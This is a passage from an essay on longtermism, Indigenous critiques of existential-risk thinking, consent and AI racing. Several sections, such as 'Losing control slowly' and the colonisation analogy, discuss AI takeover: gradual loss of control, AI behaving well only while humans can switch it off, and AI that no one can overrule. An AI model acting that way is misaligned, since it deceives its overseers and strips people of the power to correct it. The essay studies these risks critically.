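The choice of horizon also changes how much a pause in AI development must reduce extinction risk to be worthwhile. Ritchie and Mathieu report that 63 million people died in 2025. If we assume, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, each year of waiting would mean 63 million preventable deaths. On the seven-generations count, that is equivalent to the expected loss of life from about 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk, so a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about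 two percentage points. On the cautious longtermist count, a cut of one in 160,000 would be enough.

Over seven generations, reducing the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of less than five years, whereas Bostrom thought it would justify more than ten million. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the limit would rise from five years to nearly fifty. A council looking seven generations ahead could therefore easily support a pause of several years, but it would need good evidence that the pause made people safer.

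### A case that needs no descendants

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending far more to reduce catastrophic risks, even if governments count only people alive today.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates of 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war, they calculate a 17 per cent chance of at least one such catastrophe over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade. Because a catastrophe of this size would kill at least five in every nine people, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in one in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

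Their proposed measures include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the argument is arithmetic:

- A cut of that size saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
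- The US Department of Transportation values a life at $7 million or more when it assesses safety rules. At $7 million, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7 per cent a year reduces that to $646 billion.
- About 80 per cent of the years of life saved belong to Americans who are alive now. Their share is $517 billion, which is still more than the cost.

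Shulman and Thornley think the package would actually cut the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. Neither this figure nor the lower one, 0.1 percentage points, is based on measurement. To defend the lower figure, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and to judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. That seems plausible, but someone who thinks AI takeover very unlikely could reasonably say no. At most $10 billion of the money would go to AI safety and governance, so the result applies more to pandemics than to AI.

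The package costs about $2.2 million per American life saved, so a government that already spends millions to prevent one road death has a strong reason to fund it. A donor who can send money anywhere may not. Even counting all 5 billion people who would die in a global catastrophe, the package costs about $80,000 per life saved, some twenty times as much as bed nets.

Shulman and Thornley also think that the usual longtermist argument would justify policies that voters would not tolerate for long. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, governments should build sealed underground colonies and pay scientists to stay away from slightly risky technologies. Governments would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures.

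Giving more weight to future generations would not add much safety, according to Shulman and Thornley, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each new measure has less risk left to remove. In one of their examples, a disease has a 10 per cent chance of escaping and then a 10 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving the first chance removes half a percentage point of risk. Halving the second as well removes only another quarter of a point.

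Concern about the far future could still justify some government spending, depending on how much living people are willing to pay. If Americans would each give $5 a year to protect later generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could start rebuilding civilisation.

Cost-benefit analysis with discounting works for AI risk because the danger may come soon, but it would be a poor way to honour a duty to the seventh generation. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, one life now counts for as much as about 139,000 lives in 175 years. Even at 2 per cent, the lowest rate that Shulman and Thornley mention, it counts for as much as 32 of them. The seven-generations principle gives those later lives serious weight, but it doesn't specify how much a finance ministry should spend on them.

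### When the horizon moves

Each generation has to look seven generations ahead from its own time, so the horizon keeps moving. Suppose a company in 2026 builds an AI system that will fail disastrously in 2226. If seven generations is 175 years, a council in 2026 can ignore the failure because it is 200 years away, but the council of 2051 has to deal with it. The 25-year delay does no damage if people can still replace the system in 2051, but if they can't, the council's duty begins too late to prevent the failure.

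Longtermists worry about AI mainly because some outcomes may be irreversible, so this is a serious gap. One way to close it is to ask what the seventh generation will need to meet its own responsibilities. It will have to protect the fourteenth generation, and it can't do that if we leave it an AI system that nobody can switch off. We would then have failed the seventh generation even if the system had not yet caused any harm. No Haudenosaunee source draws this conclusion about AI, but it fits law 28 of Parker's text, which sets no limit on the number of generations.

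On this reading the duty has no end, but the weighted number of people it covers need not be astronomical. Suppose the living give full weight to the next seven generations, half weight to the seven after that, a quarter to the following seven, and so on. With 21 billion births in each group of seven, the weighted total over endless generations is only 42 billion people. If the weight falls by a tenth each time instead of a half, the total is 210 billion. The total keeps growing by the same amount with each group, for as long as humanity lasts, only if every generation gets full weight, and the council's position is then longtermist.

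A longtermist will say that the shrinking weights amount to pure time preference. Halving the weight every 175 years is the same as discounting by about 0.4 per cent a year. A defender of the principle could answer that people in 2400 matter just as much as we do, but that the people of 2225 will be better placed than we are to help them. That is a good reason to leave the work to the people of 2225 if they will be able to do it, but not if only the present generation can act.

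The present generation can also leave its successors the means to act. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a society could set up a sovereign wealth fund and let it grow until someone finds a good way to benefit the far future. They accept that a later government might misuse the money. The idea suits a horizon that moves forward with each generation rather well, since each council would inherit both the duty and some money to carry it out.

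### Refusing to add lives together

The reasoning so far adds up lives, an approach a relational thinker may reject. Watene judges an action by its effect on relationships, not by a number of lives. On such a view, the $3,400 figure measures the wrong thing, whatever its size.

Spending $1 billion on bed nets would save about 250,000 people, while spending it on AI safety would protect about 293,000 in expectation. Someone who adds up benefits across people would therefore narrowly choose AI safety. Someone who refused to add them up might instead compare individuals' claims one at a time. The AI money lowers each person's risk by only one in 100,000, and a net probably does much more than that for a child who sleeps under it in a malarial region. On this view, the child's claim is stronger however many other people receive the tiny benefit.

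But extinction would also end every people, language and line of descent. A relational thinker can count that as a loss in its own right, which the comparison between individuals leaves out. Thoughtful people could easily disagree about whether a one-in-100,000 chance of such a loss should outweigh a quarter of a million deaths.

Refusing to add up lives protects people from being sacrificed for enormous, improbable benefits, but it also makes it hard to say when a risk is small enough to ignore. A council could set a limit, for example by forbidding any project with more than a one-in-a-million chance of destroying its people. The council wouldn't have to add up lives, but it would still have to estimate the probability, and nobody knows how to do that reliably for advanced AI.

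### Is the length of the horizon the wrong question?

Bastian (2024) argues in *Is Long-Term Thinking a Trap?* that asking how far ahead people look distracts from how they treat one another. Bastian's main example is the Long Now Foundation's 10,000-year clock. The computer scientist Danny Hillis proposed the clock, and the foundation wants it to make long-term responsibility come naturally. The mechanism is 61 metres high and sits inside a Texas mountain owned by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, the project's main funder. The project's initial budget was $42 million.

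Bastian contrasts the clock with its funder's company, Amazon. In 2021, ITV News found a British Amazon warehouse destroying millions of unsold items because Amazon's storage charges made it unprofitable for sellers to keep them. Amazon encourages customers to buy on impulse, and its warehouse staff work at great speed on insecure contracts. A delivery driver on 2022 wages would have to work for 1,346 years to earn the clock's budget. Bastian calls the project chronowashing because it gives its funder a reputation for caring about time while his business teaches millions of people to think in the short term.

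The musician Brian Eno came up with the idea of a "long now" after he had to climb over homeless people to reach a celebrity's loft in Manhattan. He wrote that he wanted to live in "a Big Here and a Long Now". Bastian complains that the clock's supporters kept the long now and forgot the big here. She contrasts them with MacKenzie Scott, Bezos's former wife, who gave away more than $2.7 billion in June 2021 with few conditions, partly so that community groups could plan beyond the next two months. Giving groups a secure income in this way may encourage long-term thinking more than a clock does.

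This is a convincing criticism of the clock, but a longtermist who compares costs and benefits should object to the clock too. Spending $42 million on bed nets could save about 10,500 people, and nobody has shown that a clock lowers the risk of extinction. Bastian doesn't discuss AI risk or the arguments of Greaves and MacAskill.

The warning could still apply to AI. A company might publish essays about humanity's distant future while its data centres used up a town's water, and readers would have good reason to ask who funded the essays. Asking can expose hypocrisy, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI.

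Bastian also objects to the common claim that people neglect environmental damage because it lies in the future. Pollution caused about nine million early deaths in 2019, and communities of colour in the United States were organising against toxic waste by 1991. Calling the harm "future" overlooks the people who already suffer from it. Some people make the same mistake when they discuss AI. Clarke and Whittlestone mention the use of facial recognition to watch Uighurs in China, so describing AI oppression only as a future danger ignores people it already affects. The objection doesn't apply to human extinction, which has no existing victims to overlook.

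In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley argue for long horizons on the grounds that an event's importance doesn't depend on when it happens. Bastian could accept that premise, and acknowledges that studying long-term effects is useful in particular cases, such as Rachel Carson's work on pesticides.

But good relationships in the present don't guarantee that people will notice harm in the distant future. The company in 2026 could pay its workers well, take no more water than its neighbours can spare, and have the full agreement of everyone who lives nearby, yet still build an AI system that fails in 2226. Only someone who looked 200 years ahead would have a reason to object.

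## What counts as a catastrophe if some peoples' worlds have already ended?

In the nineteenth century, the United States forced many Potawatomi to leave the Great Lakes for Kansas and Oklahoma, where they had to learn to live with a new climate and new plants and animals. The Potawatomi botanist Robin Kimmerer describes global warming as the second time her people have had to adapt to climate change against their will. Whyte, in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), draws on such histories to criticise stories in which climate change brings the first great collapse. Many Indigenous peoples have already lived through the dying ecosystems, economic ruin, forced relocation and cultural break-up that many people fear in the future, so a story that begins with everyone safe leaves them out.

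### A present their ancestors would have dreaded

Whyte asks how earlier generations would see the present. Anishinaabe societies governed themselves by a seasonal round, in which authority moved between clans, bands, villages and other groups as the ecosystem changed through the year. They also made strangers into relatives. Whyte suspects they were surprised to meet American settlers who assumed they already owned the land, saw no need to become anyone's kin and dismissed women's leadership.

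The descendants of those Anishinaabe have worse health and less wealth than their neighbours, and less power to protect the land around them. Most Americans have never heard of them. Whyte argues that the ancestors would have taken all this for dystopian science fiction. They would have been horrified by how little their people had left of "collective agency", the ability to act together and run their own affairs.

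Whyte also compares losing access to a species with its extinction, drawing on conversations with Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes in Washington State. When colonisers cut a people off from a plant or animal that matters to them, the people lose the harvest, ceremonies and knowledge that depended on it, as they would if the species had gone extinct. But unlike an extinct species, one that survives elsewhere can return.

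Future dangers can still be real. Whyte quotes the Inuit leader Sheila Watt-Cloutier, who calls climate change "yet another rapid assault on our way of life", and she plainly thinks the new assault matters. The essay doesn't discuss AI, but its argument carries over fairly easily. Someone who warns that advanced AI could, for the first time, leave whole peoples unable to govern themselves could be right about the danger, even though this has happened before.

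### Bostrom's "mere ripples"

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The table gives his examples.

| Who is affected | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| One person | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| A group or region | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| All of humanity | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defines a terminal disaster as one that kills its victims or irreversibly cripples them, so that they have far less chance of living the kind of life they aspire to. He notes that genocide had annihilated "several Indian nations". He therefore ranks what happened to these peoples as high for intensity as human extinction, and puts extinction in a separate category only because it affects more people.

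A little later, Bostrom lists disasters that humanity has long experience of, including droughts, both world wars, smallpox and AIDS. He calls them tragic for the people immediately affected but says, in a remark that critics quote, that from the perspective of humankind as a whole even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He meant that they hadn't much changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or decided the long-term fate of the species.

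Bostrom's remark is less callous in context than it sounds, but it is doubtful history. Smallpox is on the list, and it was one of the main killers in the European conquest of the Americas. Heather Davis and Zoe Todd, whom Whyte quotes, put the Indigenous deaths at 50 million, about a tenth of the world's population in 1500. The conquest also gave a few European states, and later the United States, most of two continents, and it helped determine which countries are now rich enough to build advanced AI. Greaves and MacAskill look for events that put the world into a lasting state, and the conquest is a good candidate. A longtermist could therefore reject the remark without giving up longtermism.

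Other critics worry about the phrase "humankind as a whole". In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) point out that powerful people have often decided who counted as human, and grouped those they called savages with nature. They have also committed violence in the name of humanity and civilisation. Hobson works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the criticism comes partly from within the field. The criticism is a reason to ask who defines humanity's interests, but it doesn't show that humanity has no common interests, since everyone who wants to stay alive has an interest in avoiding extinction.

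### Does the last 1 per cent matter most?

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* quotes a passage in which Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years, so the second war would destroy nearly all of the history that people might have had.

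With 8.3 billion people alive, the first war would kill about 8.2 billion and leave 83 million. The second would kill those 83 million too. If the survivors of the first war fully recovered, extinction would mean the loss of about 12,000 times as many lives as the first war, based on the cautious longtermist estimate of 10^14 future lives.

The result changes for a council that looks only seven generations ahead, and most people's answer, that the first war is the greater loss, becomes the right one. Suppose the 83 million survivors grow by 1 per cent a year and have three births a year for every hundred people. They would have about 1.2 billion children over 175 years, instead of the 21 billion expected without a war. Of the 29.3 billion people alive now or expected to be born in that period, the first war would kill or prevent the births of about 28 billion. Killing the survivors would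 add only 1.3 billion to that loss.

Parfit's answer also depends on the population recovering. If it stayed at 1 per cent of its old size for ever, the war that killed the other 99 per cent would also prevent 99 per cent of future lives. Some longtermists now question whether extinction is a special case, as in Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden's 2025 chapter, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? Not in Standard Population Models*.

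One reason to treat extinction as different doesn't depend on counting people. Whyte discusses the Anishinaabe word *aanikoobijigan*, which means both ancestor and descendant, and describes people deciding what to do by imagining what their ancestors and descendants would advise. Extinction would end that imagined conversation for everyone. Whyte also quotes Larry Gross, who says that Native Americans have seen the end of their worlds and that "Indians survived the apocalypse", which nobody could say after human extinction.

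### What a people can lose for good

Parfit's comparison also applies to a single nation. Suppose attackers kill 9,900 members of a nation of 10,000. The hundred survivors can teach the language, remember the law and raise children. If the attackers kill them as well, the nation is gone. Anyone persuaded by Parfit that the last 1 per cent of humanity matters so much should accept that the last hundred members of this nation matter for a similar reason.

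A people can also end while its members are still alive. Whyte cites Dan Wildcat, who describes several kinds of removal in the United States, including moving people off their land and taking children from their families to send them to boarding schools. If enough children grow up without their people's language and no one has recorded it, nobody can bring it back after the last speaker dies.

But some of these losses turn out to be reversible. The Wampanoag of Massachusetts had no fluent speakers of their language for over a century, and have revived it using old documents, including a Bible missionaries printed in 1663. Governments can return land and recognise self-rule, though too late for people who lived and died without them. So it's often hard to tell at the time whether a loss is permanent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes the same difficulty with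 a dictatorship that uses AI to take over the world. Someone judging soon afterwards could think it very likely to last for ever and still be wrong.

A longtermist can accept all of this and reply that one people's loss is a tiny part of humanity's future. That is true of any single case, but each of the roughly 7,000 living languages could disappear as a local loss until only one was left. Whether the result would be a catastrophe depends on what people value besides welfare. Someone who counts only happiness might see little wrong with a world of contented people who all spoke the same language and lived under the same law. Greaves allows in a footnote that a large enough loss of another kind of value could in principle count as an existential catastrophe, but her examples concern how many people there are and how well they live.

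Bostrom's 2013 paper is harder to reconcile with the traditions described here. It classes the destruction of cultural heritage as endurable, but counts "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe. Permanent stagnation happens if humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Suppose people lived for a billion years in healthy, self-governing societies that kept their rivers clean and never wanted to settle space. Gage, the Apanui leader, would probably have called this a success, but under Bostrom's definition it would be a catastrophe comparable to extinction.

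In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that this "techno-utopian" approach represents too few people's moral views for the field to rely on it, and they ask for more diverse definitions. Researchers could drop the requirement of technological maturity and still count extinction and permanent tyranny as catastrophes.

### Hunter-gatherers in a refuge

Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury made a harsher criticism in a 2020 article in *International Relations*. They argued that much writing about the end of the world presents the fears of prosperous people in the global North as those of all humanity. Davidson (2024) summarises their charge about climate change this way in *The Apocalypse from Below*. Mitchell and Chaudhury also accused such writers of planning to use people of colour to rebuild existing power structures after a disaster.

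Mitchell and Chaudhury's most striking example was the economist Robin Hanson, who had written about extinction in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Hanson reasoned that a hundred survivors couldn't support industry, and perhaps not even farming. They would have to hunt and gather until there were enough of them to farm, and then farm until there were enough to return to industry. He wrote that it "might make sense to stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", who would have to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully" until it was time to come out. Mitchell and Chaudhury quoted this passage and concluded that Hanson was "quite literally" suggesting the imprisonment and enslavement of Black, Indigenous and other people of colour to make possible a future "re-generation of whiteness".

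In a blog post, Hanson replied that he had meant to hire these people and pay them whatever it took to gain their consent. He compared this to taking an experienced hunter-gatherer as a guide on a long hike, which nobody would assume meant enslaving the guide. He said he didn't much care what race the survivors were, and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour could promote whiteness. One reader suggested that his critics had misread "disciplined" as meaning disciplined by someone else.

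Hanson is right that the passage doesn't propose slavery, and he wanted the foragers to be the ones who survived. But the passage doesn't mention pay or consent either, and its word "stock" is normally used for supplies. He also suggested rotating people through the refuge from "a well protected region where they practiced simple lifestyles", without asking who would run the region or whether its residents could leave. He included foragers because they could restart progress towards industry, and he doesn't consider that they might prefer to remain foragers. Mitchell and Chaudhury could have made these points without accusing anyone of wanting slaves.

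Popular fiction offers better evidence for their wider complaint. In works such as Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and the *Fallout* video games, Ardana's *Whose Apocalypse?* (2025) finds a sudden disaster that empties the land, which survivors can then claim without guilt. Ardana contrasts this with Sumatra, Kalimantan and Papua, where oil palm plantations and fires are slowly destroying forests and peatlands that people already live in. These stories may well shape which disasters people in rich countries notice. They aren't evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is, since novelists and game designers weren't trying to estimate that.

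### Who announces the end of the world?

Davidson thinks that talk of the apocalypse is dangerous but worth keeping. It can make people fatalistic, or persuade them to accept measures they would otherwise reject. He proposes judging apocalyptic movements the way just war theory judges wars, by their causes, conduct and consequences. A movement's goals must be acceptable, and it should be humble about what it knows. He adds that it matters who is speaking.

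An apocalypse "from below" is a vision of the end from oppressed people. Davidson argues that ordinary politics offers them little because their society depends on excluding them. Imagining that society's end helps them see their situation clearly and hope for something else. One example is W. E. B. Du Bois's 1920 story "The Comet", in which Jim, a Black man, finds most of New York dead and eats in an expensive hotel that would have refused to serve him the day before.

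An apocalypse "from above" is a story told by people who already have power. It makes them look helpless and hides the choices open to them. Davidson's examples include billionaires who say that the only way to survive dangers such as nuclear war and misaligned AI is to build bunkers or settle space. The idea also applies to AI developers. A company director who says that dangerous AI is coming whatever anyone does is leaving out the company's option to stop building it.

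The test exposes that kind of excuse well, but it doesn't show whether a warning is true. If a rich man and a poor woman both say that an AI system may kill everyone, they are equally right or wrong. Davidson doesn't claim otherwise, since he is asking when people can defend using apocalyptic language in politics. But he does say that even a claim about nuclear war extinguishing the species refers to the end of a particular world, which seems mistaken. The person making the claim has a particular point of view, but a war that killed everyone would end every world, including those of people who had never heard the claim.

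Ending a social order is also different from ending humanity. Du Bois's comet destroys a social order and leaves Jim alive to enjoy being free of it, but extinction would free no one because no one would survive. An oppressed people can want the present order to end and still have strong reason to prevent an AI catastrophe, particularly one that gave its oppressors permanent control.

### Losing control slowly

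People might also lose control to AI without any sudden disaster. A ministry might let an AI system first draft its rules, later approve them, and eventually decide when to change them, while companies and armies did the same. Each step would be reversible at the time, but after some decades people might no longer understand the whole arrangement well enough to regain control.

A definition of catastrophe based on lost potential can cover worlds that have already ended. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, asks whether a catastrophe has to be a specific event, or even look catastrophic. Bostrom's 2002 categories suggest that it doesn't. They include "crunches", in which human life continues but its potential is permanently thwarted, and "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things we value.

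Greaves considers defining a catastrophe as an event that brings about the loss of a large part of the value of humanity's future. Such a definition is harder to apply while the loss is happening. If people hand over control in many small steps, perhaps no single step would count as a catastrophe. The break-up of Māori common land into individual titles was similar, since no single sale had to look like the loss of a tribe's territory.

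The definitions also differ on whether losing control would be bad in itself. Greaves says that AI replacing humans need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, if the AIs are intelligent and can feel. Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'*, argues more generally that what we ought to do about extinction often depends on what we mean by "humanity", and therefore on what we value about humans.

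Suppose that AI systems ran the world kindly and kept everyone healthy and well fed, but no people could overrule the machines or choose to live differently. Someone who adds up welfare might be satisfied. Whyte's account of dystopia gives a reason to object, because collective agency would be gone. Whyte hasn't applied the idea to AI, but it explains better than a count of happy lives why many people would find that future frightening. Bostrom's older wording, about the potential to live the sort of life one aspires to, could also explain that fear if people aspire to govern themselves.

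### Does dispossession make an AI takeover more likely?

The history of colonisation shows that capable, well-organised societies can lose control to newcomers without anyone planning the whole process in advance. Much of that control can pass through trade, treaties, debt and new property laws. If Whyte is right that settlers surprised the Anishinaabe, one likely reason is that earlier Europeans around the Great Lakes had behaved differently. French traders depended on Anishinaabe allies and often married into their families. Their good behaviour came from a balance of power, so it was a poor guide to what Americans would do once they no longer needed allies. People who judge AI systems by how they behave while humans can still switch them off could make the same mistake.

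The comparison with colonial conquest has limits. Settlers wanted land before they arrived, whereas people build AI systems and have some influence over what they pursue. Epidemics weakened many nations before or during the conquest, and nothing about AI clearly corresponds to that. Looking only at the conquests also leads to overestimating the danger, since Ethiopia, Japan and Thailand stayed independent through most of the colonial period. And we can learn something from history about what could happen if AI systems tried to seize power, but very little about whether they would try, so it can't answer Thorstad's doubts on that point.

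Colonial history is better evidence about people than about AI. Governments and companies have repeatedly used superior technology to take land and self-rule from others, which supports Greaves and MacAskill's fear of an authoritarian leader with an obedient AI. Some of those responsible also believed they were helping. Officials who sent Indigenous children to boarding schools said it was for the children's good, and the families had no way to overrule them. An AI system that sincerely aimed at human welfare, but had the wrong idea of it, could leave everyone as powerless to overrule it as those families were.

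## Can urgency about AI justify acting without consent?

The boarding-school officials didn't wait for families to agree, and people who expect dangerous AI within a few years may feel they can't wait either. Whyte argues against this kind of reasoning in two linked essays about climate change. Applying them to AI goes further than Whyte does, though Whyte allows that the argument may be relevant to other crises.

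### How a crisis becomes an excuse

In *Against Crisis Epistemology*, Whyte (2020) argues that colonisers have often defended wrongs as necessary responses to a crisis, real or not. Whyte calls it "crisis epistemology" when people see the present danger as both unprecedented and urgent. The past seems to have little to teach them about an unprecedented danger, and when the danger also seems urgent, they feel they must act at once and come to see harm to others as unfortunate but acceptable.

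Whyte gives the example of dams that Americans built in the twentieth century, partly for energy and irrigation to counter the Soviet Union. The dams flooded the land of Seneca, Lakota and other peoples. In the 1950s, the Dalles Dam in Oregon drowned Celilo Falls, a major Native fishery. A United States senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their donation, which he described as the "surrender of the only way of life which some of them knew". He called it a donation even though nobody had offered them the choice to refuse.

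Whyte's summary simplifies the Seneca case. The Kinzua Dam, which the US Army's engineers completed in 1965, flooded about 10,000 acres that a 1794 treaty had promised to the Seneca. Its main official purpose was flood control, so the Cold War was at most part of the reason. The Seneca hired an engineer who designed an alternative that would have spared their land. The government had time to consider it but rejected it, citing the cost.

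Whyte's harshest example is a carbon-offset project in Uganda. In the 1990s, a Dutch foundation and the Uganda Wildlife Authority planted eucalyptus on Mount Elgon to offset the emissions of power companies in the Netherlands. After the government made the area a national park in 1993, the authority violently drove out the residents, the Benet, some of whom took shelter in caves and mosques. Whyte quotes Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge, who reported that park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. The project's coordinators said it had improved local lives. The case shows how a good global cause can be used to excuse brutality, but it is weaker evidence about urgency, because nothing in Whyte's account suggests that anyone was trying to meet a deadline.

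In 2020, Jonathan Logan of the climate group Extinction Rebellion told a journalist, "We don't have time to argue about social justice." Whyte responds by asking what better environmental future a people would have if a forest project had driven them from their forest.

Harm can also come from people who mean to help. Whyte retells an Anishinaabe story in which the people must judge whether newcomers are showing them the face of kinship or the face of death, knowing that the face of kinship can hide the face of death. In the 1930s, the US government responded to poverty among Native Americans by reorganising many tribal governments along corporate lines. Whyte acknowledges that the official in charge, John Collier, supported tribal sovereignty, and that some people see the policy as a step towards self-determination. But the policy also undermined older forms of government and left some tribes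 more dependent on mining and other extractive industries.

Whyte proposes replacing crisis thinking with "coordination", which means meeting constant change through established bonds of care, consent and reciprocity. People who already have such bonds can act together when something goes wrong. For example, after the government moved many Native families to large cities in the mid-twentieth century, some women's households gave newcomers food, beds and advice, and kept them in touch with their home communities. These households helped people cope with a real emergency because the women already knew how to turn strangers into relatives.

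### The ticking clock

In *Time as Kinship*, Whyte (2021) compares climate policy to speed chess. A player who is running out of time considers fewer options and relies on familiar moves, without time to ask where they came from. Governments and companies facing a climate deadline likewise rely on familiar practices, including building on Indigenous land without genuine consent. Focusing on the deadline also hides how the same disregard for consent helped cause global warming, by allowing land to be taken for coal and oil.

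The main case is Mareña Renovables, a wind farm planned for the Isthmus of Tehuantepec in southern Mexico. It would have been the largest in Latin America and would have prevented 879,000 tons of greenhouse gas emissions. Some Indigenous residents resisted it because they feared for their land, expected little benefit, faced threats when they objected and had not been respectfully consulted. The project ended in 2018, largely because its backers had failed to respect Indigenous rights, including the right to consent. Whyte quotes Isabel Altamirano-Jiménez, who found that Indigenous farmers in the region wanted a share of the benefits and a collective say, and did not oppose wind power itself.

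So skipping consent also set back efforts to cut emissions, because the wind farm was never built. But one failed project doesn't prove that seeking consent is usually faster. The isthmus has hundreds of other turbines, and the dams in Whyte's first essay did get built.

Whyte objects to some appeals to urgency, but *Time as Kinship* ends by calling for "urgent action to establish or repair kinship relationships", because people without them can't respond well to anything. It also rejects finding the right technology first and asking afterwards whether people will accept it.

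### How short is the time?

The climate clock in Whyte's essay allows about 30 years for a change in energy supply, while some AI forecasts allow about one year. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The update reports that all its contributors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development a great deal. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

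Other informed people expect a longer wait. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems) would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. Someone who trusts Erdil would expect to have roughly 14 years to prepare, but should still take very seriously the one-in-five chance of having only two or three years.

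These dates change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author's median estimate for when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, moved the group's dates only slightly closer, and the November update moved them sharply. A forecast that can shift this much within a year is a poor basis for making permanent changes to someone else's land. Nor is it a good reason to relax, since the 2026 updates have mostly brought the dates nearer.

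Some evidence supports the short forecasts. In May, the independent evaluator METR (2026) criticised the AI company Anthropic for relying on a weak staff survey in its assessment of the risk from automated research. In November, after studying internal data, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

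AI systems that speed up their own development are new, so Whyte's suspicion of the word "unprecedented" isn't a reason to dismiss the danger. Much else about the AI boom is familiar, including companies that want land and water, officials who promise jobs, and outsiders who say a people's objections have come too late. People can accept that the technology is new and still learn from how earlier projects treated those in their way.

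The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That may well be a good reason, but the removal means that people who are told to hurry can't examine the best evidence for hurrying.

### Must a careful developer race?

Many AI developers say they would prefer a slower pace but can't slow down alone. Anthropic makes the best-known version of this argument. In the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026, it calls its strategy a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, the world is better off with safety-focused developers at the frontier than with less careful ones. A developer at the frontier can also study the most capable systems and have some influence over rules and industry practice.

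The argument could be right, because a careful developer might save lives by joining the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless developer would cause a catastrophe 20 per cent of the time if it built superintelligence first, and a careful one 10 per cent of the time. If the careful developer holds back, it has a 20 per cent chance of being first, and the overall risk of catastrophe is 18 per cent. If it races, its chance of being first rises to 50 per cent, and the overall risk falls to 15 per cent.

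The result changes if racing makes everyone less careful. Suppose the extra competition leads every developer to shorten its safety tests, which adds five percentage points to the risk from each. The overall risk is then 20 per cent, which is higher than if the careful developer had held back. If every company believes that it is the careful one, they may all speed up without changing who is likely to win, which adds risk with no benefit. The result depends on how much safer the careful developer is and how much its presence speeds up the others, and a company with investors is badly placed to judge either.

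In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to develop faster.

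A company can warn about a technology while building it without contradicting itself, since it could sincerely think that coming second would be worse. But a company that makes this racing argument is asking everyone else to trust its opinion of its own character, and the statement is good evidence that many informed people don't. The Anishinaabe story about the two faces describes a similar problem, in which people had to judge the newcomers by what they did because a friendly face was easy to put on.

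Even a sound argument for racing would show only that the gamble was better than the alternative, not that the 8.3 billion people exposed to it had agreed. No company could ask them all, and if every people on Earth had a veto, one refusal could stop a safety measure that everyone else wanted. Governments usually decide such things by majority vote, which is how small peoples lost many of the disputes that Whyte describes. But agreements can make the claim that "others will do it anyway" false, so a developer that uses it as a reason to race ought to work just as hard to reach them. Some developers have now proposed shared limits.

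### Data centres and the meaning of consent

AI companies can at least ask for the consent of people who live beside their buildings. In Indigenous rights law, the standard of free, prior and informed consent requires that a people agree, in advance and without pressure, to projects that affect them. The UN's non-binding 2007 Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples rules out moving peoples off their land without such consent. For most other projects, it calls for governments to consult in good faith to obtain consent. Governments and Indigenous peoples still disagree about whether this amounts to a veto.

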